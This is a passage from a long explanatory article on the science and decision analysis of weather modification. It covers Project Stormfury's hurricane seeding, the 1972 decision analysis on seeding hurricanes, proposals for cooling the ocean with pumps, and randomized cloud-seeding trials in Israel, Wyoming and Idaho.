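Robert Sheets, a scientist at the National Hurricane Research Laboratory, tried to work out how far these results should change anyone's mind. He estimated how much the strongest winds of hurricanes had changed over 12 hours in the years 1961 to 1968. For simplicity, he treated the changes as a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 12%. He then supposed that seeding, if it worked, would shift the average to −10%. An observed change of *x* percent favors the idea that seeding works by a factor of

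exp[(x² − (x + 10)²) / (2 × 12²)]

This ratio is about 5.7 for the 30% fall he used for August 18 and 2.0 for the 15% fall on August 20. Multiplied together, they favor the hypothesis that seeding works by about 11 to 1. Someone who had given that hypothesis even odds before Debbie should be 92% sure of it afterwards, and a skeptic who had given it a 10% chance should raise that to 56%.

The arithmetic is right, but Sheets was comparing Debbie with the wrong storms. His bell curve described hurricanes in general, while the project preferred strong, mature ones with well-formed eyewalls. It had passed over Hurricane Inga that same season partly because Inga was weak and its eyewall was poorly formed. If storms like Debbie lose an average of 10% of their top wind in 12 hours without seeding, the two explanations predict the same thing, so the factor falls to 1 and Debbie is no evidence for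 seeding. Sheets also calculated his winds from pressure readings, which may hide some of the variation a plane would measure.

The project's five-member advisory panel included Edward Lorenz, who had discovered how small differences in the atmosphere grow, and Charles Hosler, who had challenged Langmuir over the Savannah hurricane. In February 1970 the panel called the flights an operational success, but wrote that similar falls in wind, followed by recovery, were easy to find in the records of unseeded hurricanes. It concluded that further analysis of Debbie probably could not prove that seeding had weakened the storm.

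They still found the results encouraging enough to justify more experiments, and a government committee made Stormfury a national pilot project. *Resources* expected that once seeding seemed to work, there would be "immense" pressure to seed storms that threatened cities. Analysts at the Stanford Research Institute were by then studying whether to seed such storms.

### A safety rule that left few storms

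The 1969 rule allowed the project to seed a hurricane only if its center had at most a 10% chance of coming within 50 miles of populated land in the next 24 hours. The planners expected a seeded storm to return to its natural state before it reached anyone. They also wanted to keep land from changing the storm and obscuring the results. William Mallinger, who studied the rule for the project, added that the 10% limit was useful "politically" until scientists understood what seeding did.

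Mallinger applied the rule to past seasons and found 34 eligible hurricanes from 1954 to 1969, about two a year. There were five in 1958 and none in 1967 or 1968. Raising the permitted risk to 25% or even 50% would have made little difference. Shortening the period from 24 hours to 18 would have added eight opportunities. The project made that change for 1970, but no eligible storm came that year.

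With Sheets's standard deviation of 12%, the project would have needed about 11 seeded days for an 80% chance of detecting a true reduction of 10%, and about 125 days for the 3% reduction that Sheets also considered. Both figures assume that the project already knew how similar unseeded storms behave. The project carried out the full five-seeding experiment on only two days, both in Debbie.

The western Pacific had more storms, with about five eligible typhoons in an average August-to-October season. In early 1971 the advisory panel urged the government to solve the diplomatic and other problems of moving the project there by the summer of 1972. The United States had proposed the idea to Japan in 1965, and scientists and the Diet, Japan's parliament, had debated it at length, according to Fudeyasu (2024). An international typhoon committee gave conditional approval in 1971, but the Japanese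 and Chinese governments opposed the experiments, and by 1975 the plan had been abandoned.

The American safety rule gave those countries limited reassurance because it covered only a single day, and a typhoon seeded in the open Pacific might reach Japan or China several days later. The project expected the effects to have worn off by then, but its advisers had noted in 1970 that its models could not show whether seeding would change a storm's path. Typhoons also bring rain that people use, so a weaker storm could be a loss to some of the people in its way. *Resources* raised the same concern about parts of the United States that depend on hurricanes for rainfall.

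### What unseeded hurricanes do

The refutation came from observations that the advisers had requested in February 1970. The method depended on supercooled water, and their top priority was to measure how much of it, and how much ice, the clouds around the eyewall held. The project had assigned a plane to measure this in Debbie, but an engine supercharger failed and the plane could not climb high enough. Weickmann found that the project had no cloud measurements from above the freezing level for any of the hurricanes seeded from 1961 to 1969, so nobody had checked that their clouds held enough supercooled water for the method to work.

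Weickmann had several reasons to think hurricanes contained too little supercooled water for seeding to work. Air in Debbie's eyewall rose at no more than 6 or 7 meters per second, and much of its water turned to rain before it reached the freezing level. Radar often showed snow melting across wide areas of hurricanes, a sign that their upper clouds had already turned to ice. He also cited a calculation that freezing could release at most as much heat as the clouds released naturally in 31 seconds. This is a weaker objection to the revised theory, in which freezing was only a trigger, but that theory still required supercooled water.

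The timing also troubled Weickmann. The wind on August 18 reached its lowest measured value more than 12 hours after seeding began and five hours after it ended, by which time he thought rain and outflow would have removed the silver iodide. He accepted only one effect as real, in Hurricane Esther, where part of the radar echo downwind of the seeding disappeared for a while. Liquid cloud turning to ice could explain that, but it would show only that the silver iodide had changed some clouds, not that it had weakened the hurricane.

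In the late 1970s the project began to study unseeded hurricanes with NOAA's new P-3 research planes. Flights into the very intense hurricanes Anita, David and Allen showed that a second ring of cloud often forms around the eyewall, with its own peak in wind speed. As this outer ring contracts, it deprives the eyewall of moisture and energy and eventually replaces it, and the process can repeat. NOAA's *35th anniversary of the publication first documenting the eyewall cycle in intense tropical cyclones* describes the discovery. Natural eyewall replacement looks almost exactly like the result Gentry and Hawkins had expected from seeding.

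Sheets still defended the Stormfury theory in 1981. Four years later Hugh Willoughby and three colleagues, including Rosenthal, published the project's scientific history and concluded that its apparent successes were doubtful. According to NOAA's *30th Anniversary of Project STORMFURY evaluation article*, their two main reasons were that hurricanes contain abundant ice and little supercooled water, and that the most intense ones often replace their eyewalls without seeding.

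Landsea goes further in *Has there ever been an attempt or experiment to reduce the strength...*, saying that the falls in wind were "undoubtedly" due to these natural cycles. That fits August 20 well, when the project recorded two eyewalls and the inner one weakened first. The evidence for August 18 is less direct, although the storm's quick recovery is also typical of a natural cycle. Either way, the shortage of supercooled water makes seeding an unlikely cause.

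The project could have learned most of this sooner. Its advisers had asked it to observe unseeded hurricanes in the same way as seeded ones. The safety rule allowed this, since planes could have taken measurements in storms too close to land to seed. In August 1970 the project did send planes to Tropical Storm Dorothy for comparison, but the storm fell apart. If one intense hurricane in three replaces its eyewall during a day of observation, observing five of them for a day each would have given the project an 87% chance of seeing at least one replacement.

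The project needed a randomized trial to estimate the effect of seeding. On each suitable day, it could have chosen at random whether the jets dropped silver iodide or dummy canisters, without telling the people who analyzed the winds. This would have left half of the few suitable days unseeded. But without such a trial, the project could mistake any natural drop in wind after a seeding for a success.

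### What the project left behind

After Stormfury and a disappointing rain-seeding experiment in Florida, US government funding for weather modification dried up, but hurricane research continued. FOX6's *Change the weather* credits the hurricane-seeding projects with improving aircraft instruments and computer models, and with laying the foundation for NOAA's Hurricane Research Division and its fleet of research planes. The discovery that had undermined the seeding results also helped forecasters better predict a hurricane's strength, because a hurricane has usually stopped strengthening for the time being when a second eyewall appears.

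## The decision whether to seed a hurricane

After Debbie, officials had to consider whether to seed a hurricane about to strike a city. Project Stormfury's safety rule forbade it, but the rule had been written for experiments, and another Camille might arrive before the experiments were finished. In 1970 the Stanford Research Institute began studying the question for the government's weather agency. Myron Tribus, an engineer and then Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Science and Technology, had suggested the subject. He favored decision analysis, which means listing the possible choices and outcomes, giving each outcome a probability and a cost, and comparing the expected losses.

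Ronald Howard, James Matheson and Warner North published the result in Science in 1972 as *The Decision to Seed Hurricanes*. They imagined a severe hurricane 12 hours from the coast that would do $100 million in property damage if its winds stayed the same. Camille had done more than ten times as much, but the amount of damage hardly affects the choice because almost every cost in the analysis grows in proportion to it.

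### Three hypotheses

Howard, Matheson and North reduced the scientific dispute to three hypotheses: on average, seeding weakens a hurricane's strongest winds, does not change them or strengthens them. For each hypothesis, they gave a bell curve for the wind speed at landfall as a percentage of the speed 12 hours earlier.

| Effect of seeding | Average wind at landfall | Standard deviation | Probability before Debbie | Probability after Debbie |
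|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakens the wind | 85% | 18.6% | 15% | 49% |
| None | 100% | 15.6% | 75% | 49% |
| Strengthens the wind | 110% | 18.6% | 10% | 2% |

The middle row describes an unseeded storm, whose wind has about a one in four chance of rising by more than 10% in those 12 hours and the same chance of falling by more than 10%. The other two curves are wider because the effect of seeding would also vary from storm to storm.

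The probabilities changed by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of how well each predicted the evidence. If *x* is the observed wind as a percentage of its starting value, a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ gives it a likelihood of

(1 / σ√(2π)) × exp[−(x − μ)² / 2σ²]

In Debbie the wind fell to 69% of its starting value on the first day of seeding and to 85% on the second. The first result is about 4.2 times as likely if seeding weakens hurricanes as if it does nothing, and the second about 1.3 times. Together they multiply the odds that seeding weakens hurricanes, rather than doing nothing, by about 5.5, from one to five before Debbie to roughly even afterwards. The results were least likely if seeding strengthens hurricanes, so that hypothesis lost most of its probability.

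### From wind to damage

Small changes in wind matter because damage rises much faster than wind speed. Howard, Matheson and North fitted damage *D* to the strongest sustained wind *v* and found

D₂ / D₁ = (v₂ / v₁)^4.363

By this formula, a 10% fall in wind speed cuts damage by about 37%, and a 10% rise increases it by about 52%. Damage grows faster than the force of the wind, which rises with the square of its speed, because a stronger wind also breaks more roofs and walls and drives more seawater ashore.

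Because of the curve, variability also raises the expected damage. A storm that is equally likely to strengthen or weaken by 10% does more damage on average than one that stays the same, because strengthening adds more damage than weakening prevents. The expected damage from the unseeded hurricane is therefore $116 million rather than $100 million.

They divided the possible changes in wind into five ranges and gave each a representative value. For the seeded storm, they calculated the probability of each range by averaging its probabilities under the three hypotheses, weighting each hypothesis by its probability after Debbie.

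| Change in wind | Damage ($ million) | Chance if unseeded | Chance if seeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| +32% | 335.8 | 5.4% | 3.8% |
| +16% | 191.1 | 20.6% | 14.3% |
| None | 100.0 | 48.0% | 39.2% |
| −16% | 46.7 | 20.6% | 25.5% |
| −34% | 16.3 | 5.4% | 17.2% |

Multiplying each damage amount by its probability and adding the results gives an expected loss of $116.0 million without seeding and $94.3 million with it, including $250,000 for the seeding itself. Seeding therefore saves an expected $21.7 million, or about 19%. When the analysts varied their assumptions, the saving ranged from about 10 to 30%.

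Seeding is also the better choice for people who care more about avoiding a catastrophe than about average damage, because a seeded storm is less likely than an unseeded one to exceed any given level of damage. For example, the seeded storm has about an 18% chance of growing stronger before landfall, compared with 26% for the unseeded storm.

### The cost of being responsible

By those figures, there is still an 18% chance that a hurricane the government seeds will grow stronger. Suppose the wind would have risen by 32% without seeding and rises by 16% with it. Seeding has prevented $145 million in damage, but the public sees only that government planes flew into a storm and the storm got worse, and nobody can show the victims how much worse it would have been. Nearly all the government hurricane meteorologists the analysts questioned said they would seed a storm that threatened their own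 homes and families if they were free of professional liability.

Howard, Matheson and North put a price on this difference and called that price the government responsibility cost. It covers lawsuits, public anger and whatever else a government has to answer for after a seeded storm but not after a natural one. They set it at 50% of the property damage if the wind rose by 32%, 30% if it rose by 16%, 5% if it did not change, and nothing if it fell. The 30% figure means an official would be indifferent between a seeded hurricane that does $191 million in damage and a natural one that does $248 million.

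These costs add an average of $16.6 million to the seeded storm and bring its expected loss to $110.9 million. Seeding still has the lower expected loss, but by only $5.1 million. The two choices would be equal if every responsibility cost were about 31% higher, which would raise the average to $21.7 million, or roughly 23% of the damage expected from a seeded storm. Meteorology cannot show whether the right figure is above or below that amount. The 50, 30 and 5% were judgments about how a government ought to regard blame, and a reasonable official could have chosen figures that favored not seeding.

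The responsibility cost is also why the evidence from Debbie was decisive. With the probabilities from before Debbie, seeding would already have reduced expected property damage by $1 million to $2 million, because a 15% chance of a large benefit slightly outweighed a 10% chance of harm. Once the responsibility cost is included, the same probabilities make seeding more than $20 million worse than not seeding. A government that expected to be blamed therefore needed much stronger evidence that seeding worked than property damage alone would have required.

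#### New Orleans, Houston or Tampico

The analysis described a hurricane only by its strongest wind, so it could not account for a change of direction. The Washington Post's *In Deflecting Hurricanes, Where Do we Aim Them?* (1970) had raised that problem two years earlier. In its example, forecasters expect a hurricane to hit New Orleans, kill 1,000 people and destroy $1 billion in property. If seeding weakens the storm without changing its path, the column argued, the problem is purely technical. But the storm might veer toward Houston or Tampico, Mexico, and nobody might ever know whether the seeding had turned it.

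A lower damage total would not be enough to decide whether to seed, because seeding could shift the losses to other people. By the wind-damage formula, cutting the wind by 15% cuts damage by about half. Suppose a storm that would have done $1 billion of damage in New Orleans is seeded and hits Houston instead, and that Houston has as much property at risk. The country saves about $500 million, but people in Houston lose about $500 million that they would otherwise have kept. Measured by total damage along the coast, the seeding is a success. If the storm goes to Tampico, the people who lose are not even citizens of the country that made the decision.

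The column proposed that society as a whole bear the losses from hurricanes, though it conceded that this is easier for property than for lives. It also argued that holding back for fear of the political consequences carries as much moral weight as going ahead. Howard, Matheson and North agreed on that point, writing that officials could not avoid the decision because leaving the ban in place exposed people to a higher chance of severe damage. They recommended that the government permit seeding in an emergency, but hoped that more experiments and a study of the tactical decision would come first. They also wanted suitable legal and political institutions to make the choice.

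The public may worry more about a seeded storm's path than the analysts did. Klima (2012) found that Florida residents expected hurricane modification to change a storm's path, but not necessarily its strength. If so, any seeded storm that turned would bring blame even if its winds had weakened, so the responsibility cost should depend on the storm's path as well as its winds.

The 1972 calculation also left out deaths, on the grounds that they depend largely on storm warnings. In a later essay, included in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984), Howard argued that nobody may impose a large risk of death on another person without that person's consent. A court could forbid anyone to impose risk above a set limit unless they showed that they had insurance to pay the damages. This standard is much stricter than the responsibility cost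 in the 1972 analysis, which treats blame as an expense that the government weighs against the benefits. In Howard's essay, the people at risk have a claim of their own, whatever the total benefit. Howard suggested that someone who needed the consent of many neighboring property owners could buy linked options from them. That might work for a factory, but it would hardly work for a hurricane, when a whole coastline would have to consent within 12 hours.

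### What another experiment was worth

Howard, Matheson and North also asked how much the government should pay to learn more before deciding whether to seed. Information is worth the amount by which it lowers the expected loss, so it has value only if it might change the decision.

They started with perfect information about which hypothesis was true. There was a 49% chance of learning that seeding weakens hurricanes. The government would then seed, with an expected loss of about $77.8 million, including the responsibility cost. Otherwise it would leave the storm alone and expect to lose $116 million. The average is

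0.49 × 77.8 + 0.51 × 116.0 ≈ 97.3

Without perfect information, the best choice was to seed, with an expected loss of $110.9 million. Perfect information would have reduced that expected loss by $13.6 million for a single hurricane of this size.

Real experiments produce only noisy results. For each possible result of two more experimental seedings, the analysts calculated the new probabilities, the choice that would follow and its expected loss. They valued the pair at about $5.4 million. By the same method, one more seeding is worth about $3 million. Each seeding would cost $250,000, so experiments looked like an excellent investment, and their results would also apply to every later hurricane.

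Most of this value comes from the responsibility cost. If the government cared only about property damage, perfect information would be worth little more than $1 million, because seeding a storm that did not respond would waste only the cost of the flight. The government could therefore seed without knowing whether seeding works. A government that will be blamed for whatever a seeded storm does has much more reason to learn the effect of seeding first.

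### Replies and omissions

Bernard Power and Robert Kates responded to the article in letters that Science printed with the analysts' reply as *Seeding Hurricanes* (1973). Hilding Sundqvist wrote later that year, and Howard, Matheson and North replied again. The statistician Frederick Mosteller, who helped to reprint the exchange in a 1977 book, thought it still fell far short of the analysis the government needed. He wrote in *Field Experimentation in Weather Modification* that a full study would also have to count losses in one region that offset gains in another, the costs of litigation and damages, and international complications. It would also have to estimate how likely research was to improve the methods.

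Mosteller was describing a study to divide up research money, which is a larger task than deciding whether to seed one hurricane, but some of his missing items bear directly on the 1972 result. The responsibility cost represented all lawsuits and diplomatic protests, and it was zero whenever the wind fell. The analysis therefore assigned no cost to the grievances of a farmer who lost needed rain, or of a town in the path of a storm that had weakened and turned.

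### The analysis in hindsight

The United States never seeded a threatening hurricane, so nobody tested the recommendation. Later research showed that hurricanes contain too little supercooled water for seeding to work, and that intense ones often weaken naturally the way Debbie did, so the hypothesis that the analysts gave a 49% chance was almost certainly false.

That alone doesn't make their recommendation a bad one, because a decision can be sensible on the evidence available and still rest on a hypothesis that turns out to be wrong. If seeding does nothing, seeding the hurricane would have wasted $250,000 and left the damage unchanged. By the analysts' own figures, the government would also have taken on an average of about $23 million in responsibility costs from being blamed for destruction it had not caused.

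Because the analysts wrote down every assumption, anyone can change one and recalculate the result. If the chance that seeding strengthens the storm stays at 2%, seeding remains the better choice until the chance that it weakens the storm falls below about 41%. Few officials in 1972 would have thought that the difference between 41% and 49% should decide whether to seed a hurricane off Miami. The analysts also judged seeding and not seeding by the same criteria, and kept the physical question separate from the political one. An expert panel that only advised for or against seeding would not have shown this reasoning.

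The mistake was to use a curve for unseeded storms that, like the one Sheets used, described hurricanes in general rather than storms like Debbie. If storms like Debbie weaken just as often without seeding, the chance of a beneficial effect stays at 15%, and the recommendation reverses when the responsibility cost is included.

The choice of measurements probably exaggerated the evidence further. The 31% fall was to the lowest wind the planes recorded, several hours after the last seeding, but the curve described the change over a fixed 12 hours. A storm's lowest reading usually shows a larger fall than a reading at a time chosen in advance. Mosteller warned that when investigators run several analyses and pick one, the usual measures of confidence no longer hold, and that Bayesian calculations have the same problem.

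No calculation with those three hypotheses could have revealed the error, because they did not include natural eyewall replacement. Bayes' rule divides probability only among the listed hypotheses. When an unlisted hypothesis produces the evidence, the listed one most similar to it becomes more probable. The value of "perfect" information had the same limit, because "perfect" meant knowing which of the three hypotheses was true.

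More seeding flights could have misled the analysts further. If two more seedings had been followed by the same natural falls in wind speed as in Debbie, the probability that seeding works would have risen from 49% to about 85%. The observations of unseeded hurricanes that Stormfury's advisers had requested would have been much more useful, but the analysts had estimated the value only of further seedings. Their sponsor, Tribus, complained in *Physical View of Cloud Seeding* that experimenters were flying about half their missions without seeding "just to produce some 'randomized results'", and asked whether they should do so regardless of expense. Comparison flights do cost money, but their value depends on how well scientists understand unseeded weather, and they understood unseeded hurricanes much less well than the curve implied.

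### Ocean pumps or storm shutters

The 1972 study compared seeding with doing nothing. *Does It Make Sense To Modify Tropical Cyclones?* (Klima, Morgan and colleagues, 2011) added the option of making buildings stronger. By then the US Department of Homeland Security was paying for research on new ways to weaken hurricanes. One idea was to cool the sea in front of a storm, because a hurricane draws its energy from warm water.

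The cooling would come from wave-driven pumps. Each has a buoy at the surface and a tube that reaches 300 meters down. A valve opens in the trough of a wave and closes as the next crest arrives, forcing cold water upward. The plan called for a pump every 333 meters, or about 200,000 pumps for a square of ocean 150 kilometers on a side. Klima and colleagues assumed that the array would work as its designers hoped and asked whether it would be worth the money, without examining whether anyone could build and place it.

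Their test storm resembled Hurricane Andrew, which struck Florida in 1992, and was 48 hours from Miami-Dade County. They used past hurricanes to estimate how such a storm's direction, forward speed and wind speed might change. Three possible values for each gave 27 simulated storms. They then used a government model to estimate each storm's damage with no protection, with pumps and with different amounts of strengthening for buildings in Florida and Georgia.

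| Measure | Estimated cost | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pumps laid in front of one storm | $400–700 million per storm | Cools the sea by 0.5–1 °C |
| Pumps kept off Miami all season | $0.9–1.5 billion a year | Cools the sea by 1–1.5 °C |
| Shutters on every home in Florida and Georgia | $2.1–2.7 billion a year | Protects windows and doors in any storm |

The cost of the shutters is spread over 30 years at 5% interest and is an upper estimate.

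The benefit of the pumps depends heavily on how long the storm spends over the cooled water. In the model, a Category 3 hurricane that crosses water cooled by 1 °C loses about 7% of its wind in an hour and a half and about 15% in two hours. If it stays for seven hours or more, it may collapse. But a storm that returns to warm water before landfall can strengthen again, so the pumps have to be near the coast and in the storm's path.

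For this intense, fast-moving hurricane, keeping pumps in place all season had perhaps the lowest expected total of damage and cost. Applying every building-strengthening measure considered prevented nearly as much damage, and the results varied less. In the most likely storm, shutters on all homes prevented slightly more damage than 1 °C of cooling by the pumps. The pumps did better against the fastest winds near the center, where even strengthened buildings fail. They might also reduce the storm surge, which shutters don't protect against.

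Natural variability had a larger effect than either measure. A storm could strengthen by more than the pumps weakened it, and people on shore would then see a modified hurricane get stronger, as in the 1972 analysis. The modified storm also had a 21% chance of curving back into the Atlantic without making landfall. In that case, both pumps and shutters would cost more than doing nothing, although the shutters would remain available for the next hurricane.

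Shutters keep that advantage even if the forecast is wrong. Pumps laid for a particular storm require an accurate track forecast, enough warning and an official willing to spend hundreds of millions of dollars. Klima and colleagues feared that a few false alarms would make officials more reluctant to deploy the pumps, which would then stay in port when the worst storm came. Assuming the shutters always worked, the seasonal array was the best choice only if its chance of failing was no more than 30%. Between 30% and 60%, the best choice was shutters on all homes and businesses, and above 60% it was shutters on homes alone. Nobody had ever operated such an array, so there was no record from which to estimate its failure rate.

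These results favor shutters more than the headline comparison suggests, because the study accepted the main technical claim made for the pumps and tested them on the kind of storm that suited them best. Klima and colleagues thought stronger buildings were more dependable protection against average hurricanes. They still thought the pumps were worth testing in the field, as a supplement to stronger buildings for rare and very intense storms.

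The two measures also differ in who decides. With pumps, a government can act alone on behalf of everyone in the storm's path, but it may face claims from people at home and abroad because the hurricane is no longer purely an "act of God". Much of the benefit would go to neighborhoods with very expensive houses, partly at the expense of taxpayers inland. With shutters, each owner can decide how much risk to accept, and protecting one house does not send the storm toward another. But in the damage model's data, only about a quarter of buildings in south Florida had properly used shutters, and only 5 to 10% did in northern Florida and Georgia.

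## Rain and snow seeding: what it took to show an effect

Project Stormfury carried out its full experiment on only two days, but people who seed clouds for rain or snow have dozens of suitable days a year. They can choose at random which days to seed, then compare average precipitation on seeded and unseeded days. Scientists in Israel began doing this in 1961, and for decades their results were the best statistical evidence that seeding adds rain. A later trial there found almost no gain. Meanwhile, researchers in Idaho had traced the effects of silver iodide from a plane's flares to snow on the ground, but only in a few clouds.

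### Target and control areas

Even when a random draw decides which of a few hundred days to seed, several big storms can fall into one group by luck. Researchers therefore compare rain in the target with rain in an unseeded control area. If *T* is average rain in the target and *C* is average rain in the control area, with 1 for seeded days and 0 for unseeded days, they estimate the effect with the double ratio:

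(T₁ / T₀) / (C₁ / C₀)

A result of 1.10 means that the target received 10% more rain on seeded days than the control area would lead one to expect.

In the first Israeli experiment, from 1961 to 1967, two areas took turns as target and control. On each of 364 days, a random draw decided whether to seed the north or the center of the country. If *A* and *B* are average rain in the two areas, the estimate is

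√[(A₁ × B₁) / (A₀ × B₀)]

A big storm on a day when the north is seeded raises both A₁ in the numerator and B₀ in the denominator, so much of its influence cancels. The effect of seeding appears twice in the numerator, so the formula takes a square root.

The estimated gain was 15%, with a p-value of 0.009. If seeding did nothing, a gain this large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a hundred trials. *The Israel 4 Cloud Seeding Experiment* (Benjamini, Givati and colleagues, 2023) reviews this trial and its successors. Israel 2 covered 388 days from 1969 to 1975. It concentrated on the north, including the land that drains into Lake Kinneret (the Sea of Galilee), and used the coastal strip upwind as a control. Its estimated gain was 13% (p = 0.028). Israel then seeded the north routinely from 1975 to 2013. A third experiment, in the drier south, found no benefit.

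### How the Israeli gain shrank

Routine seeding left few unseeded days for comparison. But technical problems sometimes stopped the flights, and researchers used those gaps as a rough substitute for random assignment. They estimated a precipitation gain of 6 to 11% for the years through 1990 and no gain by 2002.

Levin, Halfon and Alpert (2010), in *Reassessment of rain enhancement experiments and operations in Israel including synoptic considerations*, re-examined Israel 2 and the routine seeding that followed, and concluded that there was no net increase in rain in either period. In a reply to a comment on this work, Levin (2011) pointed to a "synoptic bias" in Israel 2: the large-scale weather differed between seeded and unseeded days. A control area can't fully correct for such a difference. Some weather systems drop more of their rain inland and less on the coast, and if more of them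 happen to fall on seeded days, the double ratio rises even if seeding does nothing. With a p-value of 0.028, chance would produce a result at least this strong in about one of every 36 trials if seeding had no effect.

Another possibility was that the gain had been real but later disappeared as air pollution, which can interfere with rain, increased. Amir Givati and Daniel Rosenfeld had drawn attention to this pollution. Rainfall averages couldn't settle the matter because they didn't show what happened inside the clouds. Freud and colleagues (2015) wrote in *Cloud microphysical background for the Israel-4 cloud seeding experiment* that this lack of physical evidence undermined confidence in the statistics and led to a new trial. On 27 research flights, they found plenty of supercooled water over the target area. They also found that sea salt from below and ice falling from higher clouds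 were already seeding these clouds naturally.

### Israel 4

The new trial ran from 2013 to 2020. The staff who judged the weather opened a sealed envelope containing the day's seeding assignment only after they had declared the day suitable. The statisticians had assigned seeding to 7 of every 14 one-day units, but they didn't tell the staff about this balance, because staff who knew it might have guessed the last few assignments in each batch. A day assigned to seeding counted as seeded even if the plane never took off, because dropping such days could have biased the comparison.

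In the most original part of the design, Benjamini and colleagues used a weather model's forecasts of rain in the target area as the control, instead of rain on the coast. The forecasts did not account for seeding, so they estimated how much rain would have fallen without it. They had a correlation of 0.85 with the rain that fell, compared with 0.65 for rain on the coast. This cut the unexplained variance from 58% to 28%, which is about as useful as doubling the length of the trial.

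Rainfall averaged 15.8 millimeters on seeded days and 13.3 on unseeded days, a difference of 19%. The control mattered because the forecasts were also 17% higher for the seeded days, which had wetter weather. The double ratio was 1.018, a gain of 1.8%. The statisticians reshuffled the assignments 10,000 times on a computer, and 40% of the shuffles gave a higher ratio than the real one, for a p-value of 0.40.

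Seeding may still have had an effect. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 11% to a gain of 16%, which includes the 13% gain reported for Israel 2. But if the true gain had been 13%, the trial would have had only about a 7% chance of producing an estimate as low as 1.8%. Smaller gains are harder to rule out, because the trial had only about a 40% chance of detecting a true gain of 10%.

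Bad luck with the weather and a month with the plane grounded had also left the trial with 206 units instead of the planned 300 or so. Benjamini and colleagues calculated that even if the true gain were 25%, an eighth year would have had only about a 0.3% chance of making the overall result significant. The Israel Water Authority ended both the trial and the routine seeding. It had to weigh the cost of seeding against the value of the extra water, and Israel could by then also desalinate seawater.

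Seeding might work in a cloud and still add little water to a lake. One reason, which Benjamini and colleagues mention, is that planes treat only a small fraction of the suitable clouds because they take time to fly up and down the seeding line and to replace one another.

### The argument over proof

The Israeli gain was already in doubt when the National Research Council reviewed the whole field in 2003. Its committee noted that every national assessment since 1964 had found seeding scientifically unproven, with a few exceptions such as clearing cold fog. Each had called for a dedicated research effort, which the United States had never made.

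The Weather Modification Association, which represents people who work in the field, objected. Three members of the committee met four of its critics in 2004, and together they wrote *Weather Modification* (Garstang, Bruintjes and colleagues, 2005). The committee members defined proof as an understanding of processes that others can replicate with predictable, detectable and verifiable results. They accepted that seeding can change clouds and the rain from them, and called this "evidence but not proof".

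The association replied that few findings about the atmosphere could pass such a test. It added that human-caused climate change would fail too, yet the committee had written of "ample evidence" for that. The complaint is partly fair, since nobody can run a randomized trial on greenhouse gases. But climate scientists could draw on many independent measurements that agreed, while in 2003 nobody had observed the full sequence from silver iodide to snow on the ground in even one cloud.

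The association also cited a randomized trial on summer clouds in Texas in the late 1980s. Seeded clouds produced more than twice as much rain as unseeded ones, a statistically significant difference, and lasted 36% longer, but grew only about 7% taller. The small change in height fits poorly with the dynamic theory of seeding, in which added warmth makes a cloud grow. The committee also doubted that results from simple clouds would apply to the larger storms that bring much of a region's rain.

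The dispute was partly about the purpose of the committee's verdict. The committee was advising a federal agency on research, and its members said they had not judged existing state and commercial programs. Busto and Kowalski (2015) complained in a memo to Colorado's water board, *Wyoming Weather Modification Pilot Program*, that people had largely misinterpreted the 2003 report. A state short of water can reasonably pay for seeding without proof if it is cheap and the odds are good. But both sides saw that this had left states paying for seeding while hardly anyone paid for research. Proof therefore remained lacking, which discouraged research funding further.

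### Wyoming's missing storms

Both sides did agree that winter clouds over western mountains were well suited to a randomized trial, and in 2005 Wyoming's legislature approved one. In each four-hour run of the main experiment, generators on the ground seeded one of two neighboring mountain ranges, chosen at random, and the other served as the control. The first Israeli trial had used two regions in the same way.

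The planners expected 65 to 70 experiments each winter, but suitable weather allowed only 25 to 30, according to SweetwaterNOW's *UW Scientists Contribute to Cloud Seeding Research*, and the legislature twice extended the funding by two years. The 118 cases in the final analysis showed an average gain of 3%, which GAO notes was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

A gain that small might still be worth having, but confirming it by statistics alone would take far too long. A trial with the precision of Israel 4 would need about 7,000 units for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 3%. At the pace of Israel 4, collecting that many units would take about 240 years.

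### Zigzags over Idaho

In January 2017, researchers began a cloud-seeding experiment over the Payette Mountains of Idaho called SNOWIE (Seeded and Natural Orographic Wintertime Clouds: The Idaho Experiment). Orographic clouds form where air rises over mountains. The National Science Foundation supported the research, and Idaho Power, an electric utility that employed several of the researchers, paid for the seeding plane.

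The seeding plane flew back and forth across the wind, upwind of the mountains. Some of its flares burned on the plane and left a continuous trail of silver iodide, while others dropped through the cloud and left separate columns. Two mountaintop radars scanned the area while a second plane, carrying radar and instruments to measure cloud particles, flew parallel to the wind.

Ice crystals that have grown to about a millimeter give a far stronger radar echo than cloud droplets do, so if seeding worked, the echoes should trace the plane's path. The wind would carry each line of crystals away while the plane turned to make the next one, so the lines would join in a widening zigzag.

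In *Precipitation formation from orographic cloud seeding*, French, Friedrich and colleagues (2018) describe a flight on which the plane made eight runs and dropped a flare every 3 kilometers. The first radar echoes appeared as separate spots 3 kilometers apart, and later runs with two kinds of flare produced continuous lines. The spacing of the spots ruled out the possibility that the plane itself had created the ice. A plane can turn supercooled water to ice by flying through it, but that would have left an unbroken line.

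An error on the other flight provided a comparison. The seeding plane made its last four runs about a kilometer above the clouds, and the flares burned out before reaching them. Only the first two runs produced lines on the radar. The research plane met the first line within a kilometer of where the wind should have carried it. The echo there was 100 to 1,000 times as strong as in the surrounding cloud, which was mostly liquid droplets at about −11 °C. Less than an hour later, both lines extended from the top of the cloud to the ground.

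The Idaho experiment used physical attribution, which means tracing a change in a particular cloud to the seeding. The Israeli trials compared averages over hundreds of days and could not show what seeding had done on any one of them. In Idaho, the untouched cloud beside each seeded line showed what the seeded cloud would probably have looked like without seeding, and no natural process makes ice in a zigzag that matches a flight plan. Early seeders had produced similar evidence by cutting strips through flat layers of cloud, but the Idaho researchers also tracked the ice as it grew and fell.

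### How much snow

In *Quantifying snowfall from orographic cloud seeding* (2020), Friedrich, Ikeda and colleagues then estimated how much water had reached the ground on three days, giving the totals in acre-feet. One acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre one foot deep, or about 1,233 cubic meters.

| Date (2017) | Seeding time | Best estimate | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 19 | 20 minutes | 100 acre-feet | 64–157 |
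| January 20 | 86 minutes | 196 acre-feet | 146–354 |
| January 31 | 24 minutes | 275 acre-feet | 152–389 |

The ranges are wide because a radar measures echoes, not snow. If *Z* is the strength of the echo and *S* is the snowfall rate in millimeters of water per hour, the two are related by

Z = a × Sᵇ

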